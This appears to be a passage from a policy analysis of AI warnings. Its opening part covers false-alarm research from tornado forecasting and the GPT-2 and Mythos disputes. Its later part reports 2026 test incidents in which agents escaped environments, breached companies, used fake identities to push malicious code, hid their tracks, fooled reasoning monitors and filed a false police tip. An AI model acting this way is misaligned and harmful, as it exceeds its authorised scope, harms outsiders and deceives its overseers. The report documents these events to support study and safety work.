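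Failing to warn can also damage credibility. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found, according to Lim and colleagues' summary, that both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond to future warnings. Officials in New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) likewise weigh warning fatigue against the harm done when people believe they should have received an alert and didn't.

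US forecasters have tried issuing warnings more selectively. After a tornado killed 158 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had left many residents complacent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that the national false alarm ratio then fell from 73% to 70% by 2015, while forecasters detected fewer storms. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that accepting shorter notice to reduce false alarms gains little, because both lead to about the same number of deaths.

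### An experiment with icy roads

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms better than comparisons between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. As *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) explains, salting cost $1,000 in play money and an icy night without salt cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer program advised some participants to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%.

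The table combines participants who saw only the advice with those who also saw the chance of freezing. The trust scale runs from 1 to 6. A compliance score of 1.00 means that participants followed the advice no more often than would be expected from the choices of a group that received no advice.

| Program advised salt at | Times it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights missed (of 18) | Trust | Compliance |
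|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

Participants trusted the program less when it raised more false alarms. But they gave the highest ratings to the version that missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, so trust was a poor guide to how useful the advice was. They also followed that version's advice least. An organisation that rarely warns people may be popular and still leave them unprotected.

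Among participants who saw only the advice, making it slightly more selective by raising the threshold from 20% to 30% did not significantly change trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Telling people the chance of freezing helped much more. With the threshold at 20%, it raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20 and improved decisions, and there was weaker evidence that it raised trust.

The participants were students playing for a few dollars. Even the most selective program was wrong more than half the time, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source that is nearly always right. But it does suggest that campaigners could protect their credibility by saying how likely they think a danger is, instead of only choosing which incidents to mention.

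### Broad and narrow warnings

Suppose there are 100 AI incidents in a year, and 5 of them are early signs of something worse. One campaign group warns about 40 incidents and catches all 5, while another warns about 8 and catches 3. Which group does more good depends on how many warnings people heed.

If people heed 30% of the broad group's warnings and 60% of the narrow group's, the broad policy, which covers all five dangers, produces 1.5 useful responses on average (5 × 0.3), while the narrow policy produces 1.8 (3 × 0.6) despite missing two of them. If people still heed 60% of the narrow group's warnings, the broad policy does better once they heed more than 36% of the broad group's. At 40%, for example, it produces 2.0 useful responses.

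The broad group's false alarm ratio is 87.5% (35 of 40) and the narrow group's is 62.5% (5 of 8). Both are within the range of ratios for real tornado warnings, so the tornado studies give a rough idea of how much attention the broad group would lose. Trainor and colleagues estimated how the odds that people act on a warning change with the false alarm ratio. The table applies their estimates to a public that heeds 60% of the narrow group's warnings.

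| Assumption about false alarms | Broad warnings heeded | Useful responses: broad | Useful responses: narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, as Lim and colleagues found | 60% | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Trainor and colleagues' estimate for any protective action | 48% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Their estimate for taking shelter rather than doing nothing | 31% | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The broad policy does better in two of the three cases. It does worse where people have to do the most in response. That case may be the closest match for AI, because restricting a profitable technology is more like taking shelter than checking the forecast. But nobody has measured such an effect for AI warnings, and the tornado estimates could reflect differences between counties unrelated to false alarms.

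Counting only useful responses also ignores the harm done by needless ones. If people heed 40% of the broad group's warnings and 60% of the narrow group's, they respond needlessly 14 times (35 × 0.4) to the broad group and 3 times (5 × 0.6) to the narrow one. The broad policy therefore produces 0.2 more useful responses and 11 more needless ones, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of a useful response is more than 55 times the harm of a needless one.

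The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Hospital emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing one can be fatal, whereas criminal courts try hardest to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the risk of human extinction from AI calls for the emergency room's approach. One objection is that this reasoning could justify banning almost anything if the imagined disaster is large enough. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

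Price's principle is a guide for decision-makers on which dangers deserve attention, not for campaigners on how often to raise the alarm. If people heed only 30% of broad warnings, the broad policy prevents less harm than the narrow one, no matter how severe the harm would be. High stakes make it more important that people keep heeding warnings.

A group could also vary the strength of its warnings. Suppose the broad group's 40 incidents include the narrow group's 8. A group could issue strong warnings about those 8, each of which has a 3 in 8 chance of foreshadowing something worse, and milder notices about the other 32, each of which has a 2 in 32 chance. If people heed 60% of the strong warnings and 20% of the notices, the total is 2.2 useful responses (1.8 + 0.4). That is more than the narrow policy produces, and more than the broad policy produces when people heed 40% of its warnings.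 But this works only if the notices don't make people less likely to heed the strong warnings, and if someone can tell the two groups of incidents apart.

### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Warnings about AI often have no deadline, so they are harder to check than weather forecasts, which prove right or wrong within hours. They also come from companies, academics and campaigners whom the public may not distinguish, so one speaker's exaggeration could damage another's credibility. Two disputes over how dangerous a new model was show how hard it can be to decide whether a warning was false. Both concerned a developer's warning about its own model, not an accident at a deployer.

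In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version at first, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity and of preventing outsiders from checking its claims. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

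OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be misused and said it was experimenting with a slower release. Headlines exaggerated this into a claim that the model was "too dangerous to release", and many people therefore remember it as a false alarm. Nine months without serious misuse is weak evidence against OpenAI's actual warning, particularly as the full model was unavailable for most of that time. But later sceptics could point to the exaggerated version.

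The second dispute began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model's hacking abilities so dangerous that it gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme worth over $100 million to help them secure their software. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders could not evaluate the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin responded to the charge that his explanatory video had been too alarmist, and gave a 50% chance that people had overstated the model's abilities.

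Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treated the ability to find weaknesses in software separately from the ability to write code that exploits them.

- **Exploiting weaknesses.** Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two because they were looking at results for an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models had nearly mastered.
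- **Finding weaknesses.** Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, though the practical gain in finding weaknesses was unclear. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. Calling Anthropic's warning "hype" or "not hype" would therefore hide that part of it was right and part remained uncertain.

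Some sceptics also argued that GPT-5.5 had similar abilities and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. This treats a risk that did not come about as a false alarm. The argument could become more tempting if the selected organisations act on the warning and fix their software in time, because the warning will look exaggerated if no wave of attacks follows.

Developers' warnings are also harder to believe because a company that calls its model dangerous is advertising how powerful it is. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Price discusses, suggested that talk of all-powerful AI attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price thinks attacks on a messenger's motives are usually irrelevant and matter only when they bear on whether the advice is credible. Anthropic's motives arguably did matter with Mythos Preview, because outsiders at first had to rely on the company's account.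 Independent tests were a better answer to doubts about those motives than further assurances.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Even people who believe a warning may have less attention left for other problems. Critics often say that talk of human extinction distracts from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

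Headlines about AI catastrophe raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophic harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 points in the third. These headlines did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had read.

In one contrary result from the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment for the large number of hypotheses tested. The third study, with 4,800 participants, found a small, statistically insignificant difference in the opposite direction, so the earlier result was probably due to chance.

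These experiments weigh against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but they don't test crying wolf. Participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, so none of them saw a prediction fail or learned that a company's access controls had caused a frightening incident. The experiment suggested earlier for desensitization could also test this if the researchers gave participants warnings and later attributed some of them to deployers' mistakes.

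Alarming messages may also fail to persuade people even when they don't damage credibility. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action, and that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who exaggerate a deployer's mistake into a warning about extinction risk their reputation for little gain. The mistake may be more persuasive as evidence that companies are giving agents more access than they can supervise, which is what it most directly shows.

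### Reporting near misses without public alarm

Campaigners and companies can take small failures seriously without telling the public that each one was nearly a disaster. Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States have been able to report their own mistakes and close calls confidentially to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission analyses events at power plants to estimate how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage.

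For AI agents, such reports could state how many destructive attempts reviewers caught and how many tasks the agents carried out, figures that news coverage leaves out. They could also record both a deployer's mistake and a model's behaviour, without attributing the failure to only one of them.

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system of this kind for the most capable AI models in public use. Ortega modelled it on US rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which define incidents clearly and include near misses. It would work as follows:

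1. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. One claim in it might be that the model cannot help someone without expertise to find and exploit software flaws.
2. Any event that weakens one of these claims counts as an incident, whether or not it does harm.
3. The developer must tell a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency can coordinate an emergency response.
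4. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model and the relevant documents.
5. It can then require all relevant developers to improve their safety and security, not just the one that reported the incident.

Defining an incident as an event that weakens a developer's safety claim avoids much of the argument over blame. Suppose a developer has claimed that its agent won't take destructive actions without authorisation, and the agent deletes a customer's system. The deletion weakens the claim even if the customer set permissions carelessly, so the developer would have to report it. Nobody would first need to persuade the public that the model was dangerous.

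The proposal covers only extreme threats, such as attacks on infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system, so an outage in a cost tracker would probably fall outside it. A developer might also write its claims so narrowly that few events could weaken them. And deployers often see a failure before the developer does. Ortega puts the duty to report on developers, but adds that customers and companies building on a model may also need a way to report incidents.

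Quiet reporting can also fail to prevent a larger accident. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor warned colleagues that operators elsewhere needed clearer instructions, but the company did not issue any. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators made the same mistake and the core partly melted.

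## How AI agents' actions against outsiders in 2026 were explained, and what followed

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against people or organisations outside the tests. These incidents are a hard case for both claims about blaming deployers, because the testers made mistakes and the models also behaved badly. The three organisations were the deployers, and they published far more detail than Amazon did about the Kiro outage.

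### The institute's test

AISI measures how well new models can hack by giving them tasks on simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. In July 2026 it ran these exercises 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations on the open internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

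In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source software project. It used several invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But the incident was a near miss, since AISI acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

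The agents could reach outside systems without breaking out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full capabilities. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and no system monitored the runs in real time. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, took too long to reconsider.

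AISI also misconfigured the prompt in a number of runs, which led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. That error excuses some of the behaviour, but in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still acted against outsiders.

### Who blamed what in August

AISI blamed both its own test and the agents. It wrote that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but that the behaviour was new and more severe than it had anticipated.

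The developers put more emphasis on the test conditions. CNN (2026) reported Anthropic's comment that AISI had used "deliberately permissive conditions", with safeguards removed and no specific restrictions on using the internet. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. OpenAI also said that the conditions did not reflect ordinary use. These points were accurate, and AISI had already made most of them.

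Journalists gave the model a more prominent role. Liu and Gold's *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* called the incident "the latest example of an AI model going rogue", and The Record stressed that the agent had acted without human instruction. Willison (2026) instead attributed the same events to AISI, "who accidentally attacked other companies".

Experts in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about the main lesson of the incident. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and worried that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that agents from several developers had chosen unauthorised routes, although preventing this was worth billions of dollars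 to the developers.

Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to treating the summer's incidents as one problem. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of a closed environment, Anthropic and Meta had connected theirs to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so deliberately. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the agents. That is a strong argument for better supervision, but the differences between the incidents also support Hobbhahn's argument. If agents behave similarly after three different mistakes in setting up a test, none of those mistakes can be the whole explanation.

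### Anthropic changes its explanation

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used an unknown software flaw to escape a test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

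In each case, Claude was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environments. Claude Opus 4.7 extracted data from a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

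Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but overall it attributed the incidents to the deployer, and Fortune (2026) repeated this explanation in nearly the same words.

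Anthropic soon changed its explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models. On 9 September, 41 days after the first account, Anthropic said its claims about what Claude believed had been too strong, because they were based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

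In one experiment behind this change, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without anything that had come before them. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the task. The evidence was therefore clear enough for the model to interpret correctly when it wasn't trying to finish an attack.

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, so the first explanation was incomplete rather than false. It also spread first. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor dated 1 September, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the access to misconfigured test environments and does not mention the problems with the models.

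The way the developer trained the models may also have been a cause. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, including some that a model could complete only by cheating, contributed to the incidents. During a month-long freeze in spring 2026, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for such problems. But the September investigation found no single root cause, and it remains hard for people outside the company to tell whether the model or the developer's training was at fault.

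### How the replays separated the set-up from the model

AISI's report in August left open whether Mythos 5 had known that it was attacking a real person. If the model had been honestly confused by an artificial-looking test, the fault would lie mainly with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the incident with different information:

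1. They condensed the record of the original run, up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, into a summary from which the model could continue. Agents routinely use such summaries in long tasks.
2. They removed misleading words such as "persona", then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real.
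3. They let the model continue while another AI system simulated the results of its actions, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four pieces of added information, Mythos 5 usually described the attack, when asked, as harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays (the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it). If the attack had happened only because the set-up was misleading about who the maintainer was, correcting the mistake should have stopped it.

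An explicit ban had a much larger effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%, but it is clearly far below the rate without the ban. AISI had given no such instruction in the original test. The result supports part of the case for blaming the deployer, since an instruction AISI could have written would probably have prevented many of these attacks. It also shows that the instruction would not have been a reliable safeguard.

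Järviniemi and colleagues then gave eight models 100 simulated hacking exercises in which attacking an outsider might look useful. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
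| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

This comparison was missing after the Kiro outage, when Amazon said that any tool could have caused the same problem. In the earlier worked example, with misconfigured controls, an incident was only 1.25 times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. Here, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code 60 times as often as Opus 5 and nearly 9 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. A permissive set-up is a much weaker explanation for a model's actions when other models in the same set-up mostly refrain.

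The ratios are uncertain. Anthropic's newer models often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test, which may be why they behaved well, whereas Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra usually stated that its results were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet. GPT-5.5's perfect record is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because obstacles seem to have stopped GPT-5.5 more often than it declined to act.

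Anthropic's replays of its own July incident produced slightly different results. Clearer hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5, but it stopped when given unambiguous evidence. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Better instructions from a deployer would therefore have helped more with Opus 4.7 than with Mythos 5.

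A model's faults can also weaken the deployer's safeguards. Anthropic found that monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in its own tests, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A rule that only requires deployers to monitor their agents could be met with either kind.

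Järviniemi and colleagues' findings appeared on 23 October, together with Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By then Anthropic was no longer emphasising permissive conditions. Anthropic and AISI each stressed the fault they could fix themselves. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic considered the model's conduct severe, while AISI (2026) insisted that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

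### The tip to the Philadelphia police

Milder incidents followed, during tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described Claude models getting round access restrictions and submitting forms on real websites, among other things. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. The company had briefed the White House and notified the agencies, and described the real-world impact as minimal.

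The case that drew the most attention took place on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam.

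The task made a mistake of this kind easy, since live websites contain many forms that nobody should fill in for practice. But most people given the same instructions would know not to practise on a murder inquiry's form. According to a Korean-language summary on the PyTorch Korea forum (2026), Anthropic thought that clearer limits on targets and permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures. The company added that it could not rely on clear instructions alone, because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

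The police were angry at Anthropic, saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and that the delay in detecting and reporting the tip was unacceptable. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the company told them about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model submitted it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, presented the story as the latest example of AI models acting in unintended ways. The police's complaint about the company's delay would stand even if the model's action had been an understandable slip.

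### New safeguards and whom they bind

All three organisations tightened containment. AISI began building finer controls on network access, monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that tasks can be solved as intended. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default.

Anthropic paused some of its testing and training while it built a system to stop agents that try to probe or leave their test environments. It also asked outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run tests without internet access by default, and to write prompts that tell the model what it must not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access"). In response to the October report, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations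 until it had checked its security and monitoring.

OpenAI briefly went further, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds. It also introduced a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These measures mostly fix a weak set-up and, like AWS's peer review, are little evidence of how much OpenAI blamed the model.

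These measures closely resemble the limits on permissions, increased supervision and human review that the oversight claim predicts. But the organisations imposed them only on themselves or their testing partners. Anthropic states that its practices for partners do not apply to customers using models with the normal safeguards. The measures therefore create no new duty for a hospital or cloud company that deploys an agent.

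### The calls to slow down

Several campaigns and proposals followed the first disclosures, but the dates rule out some of them as consequences.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident |
| 28 July | AISI discovered its incident; AI company employees published a letter on pacing AI development |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents |
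| 4 August | AISI disclosed its incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic revised its explanation |
| 20 September | OpenAI began its pause |
| 9 October | Anthropic disclosed the false tip and similar actions |
| 23 October | AISI and Anthropic published their replays |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model |

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week earlier, so that incident could have influenced the letter, but the public reports from Anthropic and AISI came too late to have prompted it.

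There is better evidence that the incidents affected the discussion afterwards. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote that "in light of these incidents" people were increasingly talking about pacing, and that some of its leaders had signed a recent letter on the subject. In September, it said it supported a coordinated slowdown partly because such behaviour was hard to detect before release. The same month, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. These leaders develop the models, and they were arguing for limits on development. If only deployers were to blame, the remedy would be just better-run tests.

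Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

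### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's comparison, *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
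- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act closely matches what Mythos 5 did to the software maintainer. The Record had reported in August that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic rattled policymakers and raised questions about liability. Establishing that the incidents led to the clause would take a statement from its drafters or a reference in the text, because the resemblance and a plausible order of events are not enough.

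The clause also directs liability away from deployers. Unless the final wording made an exception, it would appear to make Anthropic liable in a case like AISI's test, even though AISI had opened the internet connection and turned off the safeguards. Colorado's new law, by contrast, divides fault in discrimination cases by each party's contribution. The federal rule would give developers more reason to improve their models and to restrict who may test them without safeguards.

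### How the two claims fare

The reassurance claim fits one part of the episode well. In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to the set-up, called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable, and wrote of "cautious optimism" that better controls and continued work on alignment could overcome the risk. Apart from the company's criticism of Mythos 5, this view is close to the claim's first two premises, and it was held by experts with access to the full records. The reassurance did not last, because Anthropic kept investigating and published what it found. A company with less interest in the question, or no duty to share its records, might have stopped at the first explanation.

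There is less sign that people outside the company were reassured. Journalists still wrote about rogue models, and Hobbhahn still saw a stubborn problem across the industry, despite explanations that stressed AISI's permissive conditions. The dispute was over why AI agents had attacked outsiders, and nobody could deny that they had. The incidents therefore easily met the condition that people attribute a warning shot to AI.

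The oversight claim is better supported by what organisations did than by what the law requires. Organisations quickly tightened their testing after it proved careless. But the federal proposals concentrate on developers, and the duties of ordinary deployers received much less attention. Martin was one of the few to raise them, arguing that the larger question was who bears responsibility when businesses release agents into general use. Martin also warned against rushing to legislate after each incident, and thought better monitoring and clearer civil liability might deal with the immediate failures.

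One reason for the emphasis on developers is that OpenAI and Anthropic were running their own models, so blaming the deployer still meant blaming an AI company. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a hospital or a bank made a similar mistake with another company's model.

Polls don't show clearly how the public reacted. The AI Policy Institute ran a poll in June, before the first disclosures, and Engagious tested messages in August, after them, but they asked different questions, so comparing their results can't show whether concern changed. In October, the polling organisation AP-NORC published results under the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. That finding could reflect public alarm about the incidents, existing worries about jobs and the pace of change, or both.
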